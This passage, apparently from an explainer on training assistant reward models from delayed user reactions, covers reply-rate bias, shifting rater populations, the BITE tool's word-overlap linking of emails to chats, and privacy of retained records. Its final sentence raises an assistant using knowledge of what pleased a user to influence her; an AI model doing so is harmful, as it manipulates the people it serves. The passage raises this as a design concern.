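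If the developer knew the reply rates, they could divide by them to recover the true numbers, 800 (80 / 0.10) and 200 (4 / 0.02). To estimate those rates, the developer could pick a random sample of people who hadn't replied and try much harder to reach them.

Changes in who rates chats can also look like changes in the assistant. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common among rated chats during 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the assistant had changed, its users had changed, or people were rating other kinds of chat less often. As models make fewer basic mistakes, for example, fewer people press thumbs-down over broken code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings.

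Delay makes it harder to know what a reaction is about. When Ruth judges the move to Bristol, several later conversations with the assistant may also have affected how it went. BITE links an email to an earlier chat if more than half of the different words in the two appear in both. Suppose a hotel confirmation contains 50 different words and the chat contains 200. Even if every word in the email also appears in the chat, the overlap is 50 / 200, or 25 per cent, so BITE won't ask for a second rating. This rule may miss many of the short messages that show someone has acted.

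The developer may also replace the assistant before receiving Ruth's reaction. Her reaction can still help train a reward model, but it will be less useful if the new assistant writes very different answers.

Connecting a reaction to the original advice requires a record of both. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately because of privacy restrictions, so they couldn't see whether someone came back later to say the advice had gone wrong. BITE keeps people's browsing history on their computers and, at the second rating, asks whether they will share the part recorded between the chat and the email. Three of the eight participants wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages.

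Ruth's record would include her father's illness and her complaints about her manager, though neither her father nor her manager agreed to be in it. If the developer deletes the conversation after a month, nobody can tell which advice her verdict concerns. A developer who keeps it for the follow-up should prevent the assistant from reading it, because knowing what has pleased Ruth would make it easier for the assistant to influence her.
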